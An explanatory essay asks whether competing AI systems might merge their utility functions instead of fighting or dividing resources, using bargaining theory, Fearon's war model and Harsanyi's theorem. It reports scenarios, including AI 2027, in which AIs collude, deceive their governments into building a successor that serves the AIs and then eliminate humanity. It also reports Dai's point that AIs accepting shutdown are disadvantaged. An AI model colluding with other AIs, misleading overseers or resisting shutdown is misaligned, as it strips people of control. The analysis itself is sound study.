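# Could competing AI systems merge their utility functions instead of one dominating the others?

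## What would it mean for AI systems to merge their utility functions?

Merging utility functions is a proposed way for AI systems with different goals to settle their conflict. The systems would build one new agent that pursues an agreed mixture of their goals, hand it everything they control, and stop existing as separate parties. The alternatives include fighting and coexisting under a treaty. The cryptographer Wei Dai (2008) described an early version of the idea in *trade or merge?*, a mailing list message. Writers on AI risk have returned to it since, mostly in forum posts, essays and fictional scenarios. Nobody has observed such a merger, so arguments for and against it rely on decision theory, bargaining theory and comparisons with states and firms.

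The usual illustration comes from the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who calls such agreements "values handshakes" and is quoted in the LessWrong forum's entry on the term. Humans build an AI whose only aim is to turn the universe into paperclips, aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that aims at thumbtacks, and the two AIs meet somewhere between the two galaxies. The silly goals are useful because neither AI has any use for what the other makes, so no agreement between them can rest on sympathy or a shared cause.

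### Utility, expected utility and Pareto optimality

A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes: the higher the number, the more the agent prefers the outcome. Suppose the paperclip AI's utility is simply the share of all reachable matter that ends up as paperclips, from 0 to 1, and the thumbtack AI's utility is the share that ends up as thumbtacks. An agent that cannot be sure what an action *a* will lead to multiplies the utility of each possible outcome *o* by its probability and adds up the results:

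EU(*a*) = Σ p(*o* | *a*) × u(*o*)

The sum is the action's expected utility, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose the paperclip AI would win a war with probability 0.6, the winner would get everything, and the fighting would destroy nothing. The war is then worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 to the paperclip AI, the same as a guaranteed 60 per cent of the matter. An agent whose utility rose steeply over the first few galaxies and then flattened out would prefer the guarantee.

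John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that any agent whose preferences among gambles satisfy four consistency axioms chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function. The theorem describes the agent's choices, so an AI can satisfy the axioms without storing a formula that could be copied out and added to another. "Merging utility functions" can therefore mean combining two functions or, more loosely, building a successor whose goals are a compromise, however those goals are stored. AI 2027, a fictional forecast published in April 2025 that ends in a merger, uses the looser sense. Its premise is that anyone who can align a superintelligence to a written specification can also align it to a treaty.

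An outcome is Pareto optimal if no change would make one party better off without making another worse off. Suppose one AI wants paperclips and another wants thumbtacks, and each holds the region whose ore suits the other's product. Swapping regions would leave both better off, so the original division was not Pareto optimal. This is a weak standard, though. Even a universe made entirely of paperclips meets it, because adding any thumbtacks would mean fewer paperclips. A general preference for efficient outcomes is therefore not enough to show that rational AIs would merge. Anyone making that argument also has to show that before a fight, while each side still has something to lose, both can expect more from an agreement than from fighting.

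### Four ways the contest could end

The question only comes up in a multipolar scenario, where several AI systems hold significant power and none controls the rest. The Alignment Forum's short reference entry *Multipolar Scenarios* uses the term for a world that no single AI or agent takes over, and traces it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. *The polarity problem*, a draft paper, similarly sorts futures by whether one artificial superintelligence shapes them or several do. A merger fits these definitions awkwardly because they classify outcomes, and a merger starts with several powerful AIs and ends with one.

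From a multipolar start, the paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI have four broad possibilities.

One AI system may dominate the other, either by winning a war or by becoming so much more powerful that it doesn't need to fight one. The other system's goal then has little or no influence on what happens.

The systems may divide the resources and each rule its own part. In Alexander's ordinary peace treaty, each gets half the universe. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the group behind AI 2027, divides space three ways. A Chinese system gets 50 per cent, a rogue American one gets 25 per cent, and the other 25 per cent goes to an AI that holds it on behalf of the United States and its allies.

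The AIs may stay separate and trade. Two AIs that have divided the universe can also trade, but in a purely trading relationship nothing fixes each side's share, so the shares change with each deal and as each side grows.

Or they may merge. Dai described two ways of doing it. The AIs can construct a third AI that tries to optimise a weighted average of their utility functions, and transfer all their information and physical assets to it. Alternatively, minds that can modify themselves can each adopt the same combined function and carry on in their old bodies. In symbols, the new goal is

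U = *w*₁U₁ + *w*₂U₂

where U₁ counts paperclips, U₂ counts thumbtacks, and the bargaining weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ fix how much each counts. Alexander imagines a successor that makes the two products in a 60–40 mix, matching the odds of a war. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would not automatically produce that mix, because what the new agent actually builds also depends on the shapes of the two functions.

People also use "merge" for arrangements that do not meet this definition. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, two misaligned AIs form a single entity out of hundreds of thousands of copies of both, which the scenario likens to a corporate merger. But the two AIs keep separate goals. They form an alliance because each needs the other for the time being, and at the end of the scenario they divide space between them.

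### One agent at the end, but whose?

A merger and a conquest can both leave a single agent, so the number of agents remaining does not distinguish them. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain. The definition does not specify how the agency came about. Bostrom thought a singleton could result from a decisive technological lead, broad support for creating one, or all advanced cultures converging on the same values. By his account, the paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI might each be a singleton in its own domain while they are out of causal contact, but neither would be one once they came within each other's reach.

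If the two then merge, their joint successor is again a singleton. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form one. People who expect a merger and people who expect conquest can both agree with him, but they disagree about whose goals the singleton will serve.

AIs that agree to a division rather than a merger can also end up building a new AI together. In the 2026 scenario, the AIs do not trust one another to respect the three-way split, so they jointly design another AI, Consensus-1, to enforce it. Bostrom allowed for a singleton that does little more than enforce certain background conditions while its inhabitants pursue their own goals, and Consensus-1 looks like an example. Its purpose is to protect the boundaries between separate projects, whereas the joint successor in a merger pursues a single combined project.

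A merger can also be hard to distinguish from domination, because the weights can be very unequal. In a December 2025 talk, *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Beren Millidge argued that a group mind devoted to paperclips would struggle to recruit members who do not care about paperclips. A commenter replied that this misunderstands how merging is supposed to work, because a newcomer who wants staples and has 1 per cent of the bargaining power would join a mind that then cares 99 per cent about paperclips and 1 per cent about staples, and both can benefit. The reply seems right, but a 99-to-1 merger is close to what most people would call domination. How much the smaller party gains from its 1 per cent depends on how much it values a first small share of the universe.

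Who takes part in the merger also matters. AI 2027 describes a scenario in which an American AI and a Chinese AI with different misaligned goals merge, and their joint successor later kills nearly all of humanity. The two AIs compromise with each other but still dominate the people outside the agreement, and combining two sets of goals doesn't make that domination any gentler.

### Nash equilibrium and Nash bargaining

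Discussions of merger often confuse two ideas that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. The Nash bargaining solution is a rule for choosing among the deals open to the parties. It selects the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point, which is what each expects to get if they reach no deal.

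Some invented numbers show how far apart the two can be. Suppose each AI must decide whether to build weapons or hold back, and that the payoffs, with the paperclip AI's utility first in each pair, are these:

| | Thumbtack AI holds back | Thumbtack AI arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Paperclip AI holds back** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.8 |
| **Paperclip AI arms** | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.4 |

The paperclip AI does better by arming whatever the thumbtack AI does. It gets 0.8 instead of 0.5 if the thumbtack AI doesn't arm, and 0.4 instead of 0.1 if it does. The same is true for the thumbtack AI, so both arm and each gets 0.4. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome where neither AI can do better by changing its choice alone. Both would still prefer the top-left cell, where neither arms.

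If the two AIs bargain over how to divide all the matter, with 0.4 each as the disagreement point, Nash's bargaining rule gives them half each. But holding back and accepting half is not an equilibrium of the game in the table, since either AI could accept the other's promise to hold back, then arm and collect 0.8. Nash's rule identifies a reasonable deal but gives no reason to expect that either AI will keep it, because this kind of bargaining theory belongs to cooperative game theory, which assumes that something outside the game enforces agreements.

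The claim that AIs would merge involves questions about both bargaining and equilibrium. What goes into the combined utility function, and with what weights, is a bargaining question, and the Nash solution is one of several candidate answers. Whether each AI would hand over all its resources, rather than pretend to and keep some back, is a question about equilibrium, which the existence of a fair set of weights does not settle. Even if AIs could bind themselves to a merger, it would remain unclear which merger they would choose, since many different agreements might be stable once somebody can enforce them.

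Jesse Clifton's *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (2020) separates optimality from equilibrium in a related problem, because neither implies the other. It models AI developers as players in a game whose moves are the systems they deploy, and lists two guarantees we would ideally have: that the results are optimal by some welfare function, which might combine total utility, fairness and other aims, and that the deployed agents are in equilibrium. In the table above, both AIs arming is an equilibrium, but it scores poorly under almost any welfare function.

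Equilibrium analysis and Nash's bargaining rule are easy to confuse partly because they give the same answer in some settings. Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 that when two impatient parties take turns making offers, the game has a single subgame-perfect equilibrium. Later work found that as the delay between offers shrinks, the equilibrium division approaches the one Nash's rule selects. But Rubinstein's game ends when someone accepts an offer, and the parties then receive what they agreed. Two AIs that agreed to merge would still have to dismantle themselves, which is the risky part.

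A completed merger would end the strategic interaction between the original AI systems, because a single successor would maximise their joint utility function. This is much of the appeal of merging, and it also means that the hard questions are mostly about the steps leading up to the handover to the successor.

### How the idea developed

In a July 2008 message to SL4, a mailing list for speculation about superintelligence and other far-future technology, Dai compared two AIs to two companies choosing between a contract and a merger. He suggested that merging would suit AIs so well that any society of them might voluntarily become a singleton. But he noted that self-modifying minds might need a trusted third party to verify the deal, and there would be none once only two blocs remained.

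Alexander published his version ten years later in a blog post, *The Hour I First Believed*. Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed*, a reader's page about the post, notes that he published it on 1 April, which gave him deniability, and that its main subject is cooperation across a multiverse. The same page quotes another writer's earlier suggestion that agents across all possible worlds should adopt a single compromise set of preferences. The paperclip and thumbtack passage was one step in that larger speculation, and it is the part that people still use as a standard reference.

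*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (Dai, 2019) considers what would follow if AIs could merge their utility functions. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that people should care less about future robots' values than about whether the robots keep the law, since robots that rely on law to keep peace among themselves might respect human property too. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would not need law to keep that peace, so trying to preserve today's legal institutions for that purpose would probably be futile. He also saw a problem for safety research, because an AI that lets humans shut it down or alter it seemingly could not merge with one that does not, and so would be at a competitive disadvantage. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (Bayesian Investor, 2022) summarises the ideal form of what the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expects, in which AIs read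 each other's code, negotiate, and adopt a shared utility function.

AI 2027, which Alexander co-wrote, describes a scenario in which American and Chinese AIs persuade their governments to replace both of them with a "consensus" successor. The public believes the successor will serve both nations, but it serves the two AIs. Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, accepted that the AIs had reason to cooperate but doubted that they could manage it. The weaker AI could hardly check the stronger one's work, and values spread through a whole neural network may be very hard to extract and recombine. He thought the AIs might prefer a weighted lottery over which of them survives, though he saw enforcement problems there too. In his keynote at the end of 2025, Millidge treated merging as one of several ways AI could undermine the assumption in economics that agents are fixed and indivisible. He thought it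 very possible that the outcome would just be the singleton again.

The 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project reuses Consensus-1 from AI 2027, this time to enforce a division of space. Its author reports that he first tried an ending without any such AI, then one in which it upheld the interests of many nations, and ran into problems with both. He could not tell whether its return reflected something real or his own lack of imagination. Because he took the idea from AI 2027, the two scenarios are not independent evidence that rival AIs would build such an AI.

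## Why might rivals merge rather than fight, trade or divide the spoils?

The claim that rational AIs would merge needs two arguments, one that they can find an agreement both prefer to war, and another that they would prefer merging to other agreements, such as a border treaty or trade. Political scientists developed the first argument to apply to states. The second comes from Dai's mailing list message and Alexander's passage on paperclips and thumbtacks, and is much less developed.

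### The bargaining range

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states ever fight, given that war is costly and both sides know this beforehand. Both would have done better to reach the war's eventual settlement without fighting. To explain a war, one therefore has to show what kept the two sides from a bargain both would have preferred, not just that each expected to gain from fighting.

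His model has two parties, A and B, who dispute something worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins with probability *p*, the winner takes everything, and fighting costs A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*. War is therefore worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. If the parties value a share simply by its size, both prefer a settlement that gives A the share *x* whenever

*p* − *a* < *x* < *p* + *b*

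Suppose two AI systems, A and B, could fight over resources worth 1 to the winner. A would win with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 0.1 from the fighting itself. A expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, so it accepts any share above 0.5. B expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so it accepts any share above 0.3. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is therefore better than war for both. This range is 0.2 wide, the sum of the two sides' losses from fighting, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

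Alexander's 60–40 merger uses the same odds, which both of his AIs know and agree on. With equal costs, 0.6 is the midpoint of Fearon's range, but the model gives no reason to choose it. If A could make one final demand and B could only accept it or fight, A would ask for 0.7.

Fearon's result also assumes that each party likes a sure half at least as much as a fifty-fifty gamble on all or nothing. He thought this was a safe assumption for state leaders, who normally want to keep their territory and power, with Hitler as a possible exception. I would be less willing to assume it of AIs, whose goals could take almost any form.

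Suppose each AI values a share *x* at *x*², so half the universe is worth only a quarter as much as the whole. War is still worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, because the winner takes everything. But A now needs a share of about 0.71 to match what it expects from war, and B needs about 0.55. These shares add up to more than the whole, so no division satisfies both. An AI whose project needs nearly all the matter within reach would have preferences like these.

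### What war would cost an AI

In the passage LessWrong quotes, Alexander gives four reasons for the two AIs not to fight. Either might lose and disappear completely. Both would put resources into weapons instead of paperclips or thumbtacks. The winner might be so weakened that a third party could prey on it. And a losing superintelligence might resort to a scorched-earth strategy, such as setting off vacuum collapse, a hypothetical catastrophe that would destroy the universe.

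Fearon's model includes the danger of losing in the probability *p*, not in the costs of war, and one side's loss is the other's gain. This danger strengthens the case for a deal only if the parties dislike risk. Alexander's other three reasons all involve destroying value that the two sides could have shared, so they widen the bargaining range.

Alexander adds that superintelligences might both be able to predict who would win and how, which would make fighting unnecessary. This is hard to reconcile with his 60–40 mix. If both know that A would certainly win, *p* is 1, and if A would lose 0.1 by going to war, it will accept nothing below 0.9. B then gets at most a tenth of the universe for not fighting. A 60–40 split requires either uncertainty about the outcome or a loser that can do enormous damage. If B were sure to lose the war but could make A lose 0.4 by fighting it, A would settle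 for anything above 0.6. Better foresight makes agreement easier, but it could also make the terms very unequal.

### How bargaining can fail

Fearon considered three explanations for why even rational states fight: private information, commitment problems and indivisible goods. Supporters of the merger view expect advanced AIs to handle all three problems better than states do.

Rivals may fail to reach a deal when each has private information about its own strength. Suppose A thinks it would win a war with probability 0.8, while B, which has a hidden weapon, puts A's chances at 0.5. If fighting would lose each side 0.1 of the value of what is at stake, A will demand at least 0.7 of that value and B will concede at most 0.6. Rational parties with the same information should arrive at the same estimate, so they could in principle solve the problem by talking. But each gains by exaggerating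 its strength, so neither has reason to believe the other.

Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance, and Japan had much better intelligence about the forces on both sides. Japan could not change Russian minds by announcing that its army was good. Explaining how it planned to win might have been more convincing, but would have made winning less likely.

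An AI could perhaps do better by opening its code and records to inspection. Suppose B claims to have a hidden weapon. A could commit in advance to giving B a larger share if an agreed check confirms the claim, and could make this believable by building the commitment into the joint successor while B watches. The two could also agree on each side's odds of winning by running a simulated war, or by fighting a real one confined to a small part of their territory. These proposals would help in simple cases. But B reveals useful information just by admitting that it has a secret weapon, and if the secret is a way to cheat on commitments, the procedure could fail just where A relies on it.

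A commitment problem can prevent a deal even when neither side has secrets. Fearon compares the parties to two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help, because the one who gets shot can't retaliate.

A first-strike advantage can also narrow or eliminate the bargaining range. Suppose A would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked first, but only 0.45 if B did, and fighting would lose each side 0.1 of the value at stake. To remove A's temptation to attack, a settlement must give A at least 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65. To remove B's, it must give A no more than 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55, so no settlement can do both. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages between states had often been large enough to rule out peace. He thought they more plausibly narrowed the range and made other problems worse.

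*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies his theory to states racing to build superintelligence, and argues that private information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state succeeds. Supporters of merger think AIs could avoid such a war by methods that states lack, such as reading each other's code or building the successor together, though whether any of these would enforce a deal is disputed. AIs might also be worse than people at keeping promises. A government can usually find and punish a person, who has one body in one place, but a program that can copy itself anywhere may be much harder to hold to an agreement.

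Indivisible goods are the least troubling of Fearon's explanations for war. Only one prince can sit on a throne, but rivals can often compensate the loser with money, take turns, or draw lots. Fearon notes that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. Matter and energy divide easily, so the paperclip and thumbtack AIs should rarely face this problem.

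A lottery works only if the loser accepts the result. Suppose A and B draw lots for the whole prize, and A has a 0.6 chance of winning the draw. A loser that accepts the result gets nothing, but by fighting, A could expect 0.5 of the prize and B could expect 0.3. Either loser would therefore start the war that the draw was supposed to prevent. This helps explain why Powell (2006) argued that indivisible goods are really a commitment problem and not a separate explanation of war. AIs that prefer gambles to shares face the same difficulty. They could agree on a lottery, but they would need some way to enforce it.

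Fearon also treats each state as a single actor and sets aside wars in which leaders take the gains while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. An AI made up of many copies with somewhat different interests could have a similar problem if the copies that chose to fight did not bear the losses.

### One inspection instead of endless contracts

Even if nothing goes wrong, Fearon's argument is only a reason to settle peacefully. A treaty dividing the universe would avoid the losses of war just as well as a merger would.

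Dai tried to show why AIs would go further by comparing them with two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because neither knows everything the other knows. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but take on more agency costs, the costs of getting managers and employees to act in the owners' interests. For companies, whether trading or merging is better depends on which costs are larger.

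Two AIs would face the same costs if they traded. Dai thought merging would be far more attractive to them than to companies, because a new AI built to pursue the combined utility function would not need permanent supervision. The original AIs would only have to verify, while building it, that it would try to optimise the agreed function. He expected this to be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running.

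The further ahead two AIs plan, the more they gain by accepting a single loss to avoid a permanent one. If trading wasted 1 per cent of what they produced each year, they would recover even the loss from an inspection that used up ten years' output after a thousand years without that waste. That is not long for agents that plan to fill galaxies, but an AI that cared mainly about the next century would have reason to keep trading.

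Merging avoids agency costs only if the successor keeps its goal without supervision. Copies of it working far apart would have different experiences and might modify themselves, and if their goals drifted, the agency costs would return. A mistake in the initial check would also do more harm than a bad contract, because an AI can stop trading with a partner it catches cheating, but once it has handed everything to a faulty successor, it no longer exists to intervene.

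Dai saw another possible gap in his argument, which seems to depend on the view that an intelligence is only a process for optimising something. He had previously argued against that view. He suggested that an intelligence might first satisfy the goals that don't fit it, such as answering philosophical questions, after which its remaining work would look like optimisation. On that account, an AI still unsure what it wants has a good reason to postpone merging.

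### Why not just divide the universe?

Alexander gave two reasons for preferring a merger to a treaty that gives each AI half the universe. Some resources may be better for making paperclips and others for making thumbtacks, and a merged AI could put each to its best use without any trade. It could also present a united front if a third party threatened it.

An example with two regions illustrates the gain from better use of resources. One region can yield 2 units of paperclips or 1 of thumbtacks, and the other can yield 1 unit of paperclips or 2 of thumbtacks. If a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI each get half of each region, each makes 1.5 units of its product. A merged AI could devote each region to the product that suits it and make 2 units of each. But a sensible treaty would achieve the same result by giving each AI the region that suits it. Merging does better only if the best use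 of resources keeps changing, perhaps because the AIs keep inventing new methods, and they would otherwise have to renegotiate repeatedly. This part of Alexander's case therefore depends largely on Dai's point about the costs of trading.

A united front against an attacker is harder to achieve by treaty than by merger, because each AI in an alliance would be tempted to save its own strength or make a private deal with the attacker.

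Fearon's work suggests another advantage of merging, because the things parties bargain over are often sources of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. One of the main reasons was that the Finns did not trust him not to use the islands to press for more. The two countries then fought a damaging war that, in Fearon's view, both had clearly wanted to avoid. AIs dividing the universe could have similar worries, since either could turn its share of matter and energy into weapons. A completed merger would remove this worry because there would no longer be two sides.

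It is less clear how serious the problem would be for AIs. Fearon found that it leads to war only when even the smallest feasible transfer of territory would sharply change the odds of victory. Two AIs that can divide matter finely might be able to adjust a border so that neither gains a dangerous advantage.

Partition also has the large advantage of leaving both sides able to fight. If A has 0.6 of the universe and B has 0.4, each has more than it could expect from a war, and either can still resist if the other breaks the treaty. The division partly enforces itself, at least while the odds stay the same and neither side gains much by striking first. Both AIs must give up that protection to merge. Alexander was describing "superintelligences that trusted each other", and AIs without that trust may see partition as much safer than creating a joint successor.

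### Staying separate under a shared law

Rivals could also keep their different goals, stay separate and trade under a common legal system. Hanson's *Prefer Law to Values* argues for this kind of future, although it is mainly about relations between humans and robots. Hanson had attended a workshop where two dozen experts mostly agreed that it was very important for future robots to have the right values. He thought they were overlooking the larger issue.

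Someone choosing a country to retire to, he argued, would look for people they liked, low prices and protection from theft, rather than survey the inhabitants' values. As long as robots are about as capable as humans, humans should want them to be productive and law-abiding. Once robots are vastly more capable, humans would be like retirees, with few skills to sell but property to live on. If the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law that protected that property, humans could have a long and prosperous future.

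Applied to rival AIs, Hanson's argument implies that they don't need to agree on how the universe should be used. Each can benefit from the others' work as long as the law prevents them from robbing one another.

*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* replies to Hanson that there is much more to gain from shared values. It asks the reader to compare what they gain by trading with the world economy with what they would gain if that economy's greatest wish were to please them. A joint successor would give each AI part of this second benefit, since it would care directly about both paperclips and thumbtacks. But a party with little bargaining weight might gain less from the successor's concern than from secure property and a chance to trade.

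Property is secure only if stronger parties have reason to respect it. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* starts from the calculation that a powerful creature would seem to gain by seizing a human's property whenever its value, minus what it takes to steal it, exceeds the value of anything the human might produce with it. Its author once thought that law would protect humans only while AI was about as weak as they were, but later came partly to agree with Hanson. The same calculation applies to a weak AI dealing with a strong one. Law can change the result by making theft less worthwhile, especially if other powerful parties depend on the same law and will defend it.

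Dai's 2019 reply to Hanson challenges that last condition. It argues that AIs able to merge would not need law to keep the peace among themselves. Even AIs that stayed separate might use one set of rules among themselves and another for weaker outsiders. European states, for example, often fought each other, yet they divided most of Africa with little fighting between them.

Critics of this reply point out that some AIs would be better at coordinating than others, and that the ability may grow only gradually. When humans hand over control of the world, AIs may be only modestly better at it than humans are. In that case they would still need contracts, courts and trade. Power would also concentrate gradually, giving people a chance to notice the danger and respond before a single agent forms. Supporters of the merger view answer that slow progress can still end with AIs acting as one agent,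 and that current AIs' inability to merge is weak evidence of what far more advanced ones could do.

Some supporters also expect competition to speed up merging, because groups of AIs that coordinate well should beat groups that don't. Evolution gives a reason to doubt this, because cooperation does not spread automatically among organisms when a selfish one can take the benefits without contributing. AIs could avoid this problem if they could reliably make cooperation mutual, but that again depends on whether they can enforce agreements.

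How soon AIs can merge matters a great deal to anyone too weak to demand a large share. If AIs spend decades trading under human law first, humans and weaker AIs may have time to secure a place in the eventual deal. Once the last powerful rivals have merged, there may be nobody left with both the strength and the motive to enforce the weaker parties' claims.

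## What would the combined utility function be, and who gets what weight?

An AI that enters a merger gives up its territory, its weapons and any later recourse, so what it gets depends on what the joint successor maximises. Dai proposed a weighted average of the original utility functions. There are strong mathematical reasons for using a formula of this kind, but no comparable reasons for choosing any particular weights. A small change in the weights can decide whether a party gets half of what it wants or nothing.

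### A hundred units of each resource

Suppose the two regions in the earlier example each hold 100 units of material. A unit from X makes 2 clips or 1 tack, and a unit from Y makes 1 clip or 2 tacks. The paperclip AI's utility is the number of clips, and the thumbtack AI's utility is the number of tacks.

Splitting each region in half yields 150 clips and 150 tacks, while a successor that turns X into clips and Y into tacks makes 200 of each. Turning everything into clips yields 300 clips and no tacks, and turning everything into tacks yields 300 tacks and no clips.

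The Pareto optimal outcomes form two straight edges that meet at a corner, (200, 200). Each extra clip means 2 fewer tacks on the edge from the corner to (300, 0), and each extra tack means 2 fewer clips on the edge from the corner to (0, 300).

Now give the successor a weight *w* on clips and 1 − *w* on tacks:

U = *w* × clips + (1 − *w*) × tacks

The merged AI turns X into clips if 2*w* is more than 1 − *w*, which is true when *w* is above 1/3. It turns Y into clips if *w* is more than 2(1 − *w*), which is true when *w* is above 2/3.

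| Weight on clips | Clips | Tacks |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | 0 | 300 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | 200 | 200 |
| Above 2/3 | 300 | 0 |

Weights of 0.4 and 0.6 produce the same universe. At a weight of 0.7, the successor makes no tacks, although its utility function gives them 30 per cent of the weight. The merger would then have the same effect as one system dominating the other.

The forum's suggestion of a compromise "in proportion to power" therefore needs care. Suppose a war would destroy a sixth of all output, so the winner could make 250 of its product instead of 300. If the paperclip AI would win with probability 0.7, the thumbtack AI can expect 0.3 × 250 = 75 tacks from fighting. A successor that gave paperclips a weight of 0.7 and tacks a weight of 0.3 would make no tacks, so the thumbtack AI should refuse the merger.

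The sudden jump happens because each AI values its three-hundredth item as much as its first, so the successor has no reason to make some of each. If each AI's utility were instead the square root of the number of its items, a successor with *w* = 0.7 would make about 219 clips and 161 tacks. Even at *w* = 0.9, it would make about 14 tacks. Mergers are much safer for a weak party when both sides have diminishing returns, but an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible does not have diminishing returns.

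### Why a weighted sum?

By the 1950s many economists had given up on treating social welfare as a sum of individual utilities, because they saw no sound way to measure and compare the utilities. The economist Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, revived the sum with a theorem about gambles. Applied to a merger, it has three assumptions:

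- Each original AI's preferences among gambles satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
- The successor's preferences satisfy them too.
- If every original AI finds option *x* at least as good as option *y*, so does the successor.

The pseudonymous forum writer Diffractor, in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, gives the conclusion in its general form. The successor's utility function must be

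U = *b* + *a*₁U₁ + *a*₂U₂

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are not negative. The constant *b* affects no choice, so this is Dai's weighted average in all but name.

A fair coin toss between (300, 0) and (0, 300) shows why. The paperclip AI expects 150 clips from the toss and the thumbtack AI expects 150 tacks, which is what each would get by halving the regions. Both original AIs are therefore indifferent between the toss and the equal split, so the successor must be too. Because the successor maximises expected utility, it values the toss at the average of its values for (300, 0) and (0, 300), so its value for (150, 150) must equal that average. The same reasoning applies to every gamble, whatever the odds, and only weighted sums plus a constant satisfy the requirement in every case.

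*Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism* uses a similar lottery to argue that a world where two people have utilities of 2 and 0 is as good as one where both have 1. That conclusion requires equal weights. The three assumptions above don't imply equal weights, and two AIs of unequal strength would have no reason to agree to them.

By the same argument, a successor that maximizes a weighted sum cannot care about fairness between its two makers as a separate goal. It sees no difference between sharing the universe and tossing a coin for all of it. Partly for this reason, Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematics of rational agents, rejects the independence axiom, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four. He thinks rational agents should be able to lock in a value such as fairness if they have agreed to it.

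Another theorem gives almost the same formula without assuming that the successor obeys the axioms. *A fungibility theorem* credits it to the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong. Suppose the AIs can choose any plan for the successor's whole future, including a random choice between plans, and compare plans by the expected clips and tacks. Then any Pareto optimal plan maximises some weighted sum of the two, with nonnegative weights. On a graph of expected clips and tacks, a ruler can rest against any point on the frontier without cutting into the outcomes behind it. The ruler's slope gives the ratio of the weights, which is the rate at which the successor will exchange clips for tacks.

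This is a good reply to Garrabrant's objection if the AIs can foresee every option, but a weaker one if they might not. If they want a fair outcome and can identify it now, they can look for the weights that produce it. A successor that also valued fairness could not then give one of them more without giving the other less.

Suppose they agree on a weight of *w* = 0.6 for clips, expecting 200 of each product, and the successor later finds a way to make 1.5 clips from a unit of Y. A unit of Y is now worth 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 as clips and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 as tacks, so the successor makes only clips. With *w* = 0.5, it would have kept making 200 tacks. The thumbtack AI should therefore have insisted on the lower weight, even though both weights led to the same expected output at the time of the merger.

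Risk-neutral AIs might accept such surprises in advance. Suppose two discoveries are equally likely, and exactly one will happen: either Y turns out to yield 3 clips per unit, or X turns out to yield 3 tacks per unit. With equal weights, the successor will make either 500 clips or 500 tacks. One party will end up with nothing, but each expects 250 of its product, more than the 200 it would get if the successor always split the regions. An AI that values every item equally should therefore take the deal, provided it can trust that its partner does not already know which discovery is coming.

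Commenters on *A fungibility theorem* disagreed about whether to use fixed weights. One pointed out that a bargaining rule can recommend different weights for different sets of options. To get the weights, the parties must first work out the outcome they want, so building a maximiser to find that outcome again seems redundant. They could instead give the successor both utility functions and the bargaining rule. Another commenter replied that if the parties assign probabilities to all the sets of options they might face, they can still use a single set of weights for the whole plan. This works mathematically, but the parties would need considerable foresight. It also assumes that they share the same probabilities; if they don't, both may prefer weights that change as evidence arrives.

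### There is no common unit

The weights have no clear meaning until the parties choose a scale for each utility function. A utility function describes an agent's choices, and multiplying it by ten or adding a thousand to it doesn't change those choices. The thumbtack AI would behave the same whether it counted tacks singly or in boxes of ten.

The successor would behave differently. If the thumbtack AI's function counts boxes of ten tacks, a successor with "equal" weights values a unit of Y at 1 when used for clips and only 0.2 when used for tacks, so it makes 300 clips and no tacks. Turning Alexander's 60–40 odds into weights of 0.6 and 0.4 therefore requires a rule for comparing the units.

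An obvious rule is to rescale each function so that its worst possible outcome scores 0 and its best scores 1. In the example both products range from 0 to 300, so one clip counts the same as one tack. Now suppose the AIs discover a third region that can make 600 clips but no tacks. The maximum number of clips rises to 900, so after rescaling a clip counts a third as much as a tack. With equal weights, the successor turns all of X and Y into tacks and makes 600 clips and 300 tacks. Because of the discovery, the paperclip AI loses all the clips it would have gotten from X.

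*Intertheoretic utility comparison* compares several other ways to normalise utilities. One uses the gap between the worst outcome and the average result of a random policy, but according to the post, it is hard to give this gap any meaning. Another gives every function the same variance, a measure of how widely its values spread. The philosopher Owen Cotton-Barratt showed that this method resists strategic lying in some circumstances, as long as whoever reports a utility function doesn't know what the others will be. AIs negotiating a merger would probably not meet that condition, because they would be studying each other closely.

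Even if every AI reports its utility function honestly, one could rewrite its own goals before the talks to get better terms. An inspection of its code would then find no lie, so the other side would need to know what the AI wanted earlier, perhaps from records of its training.

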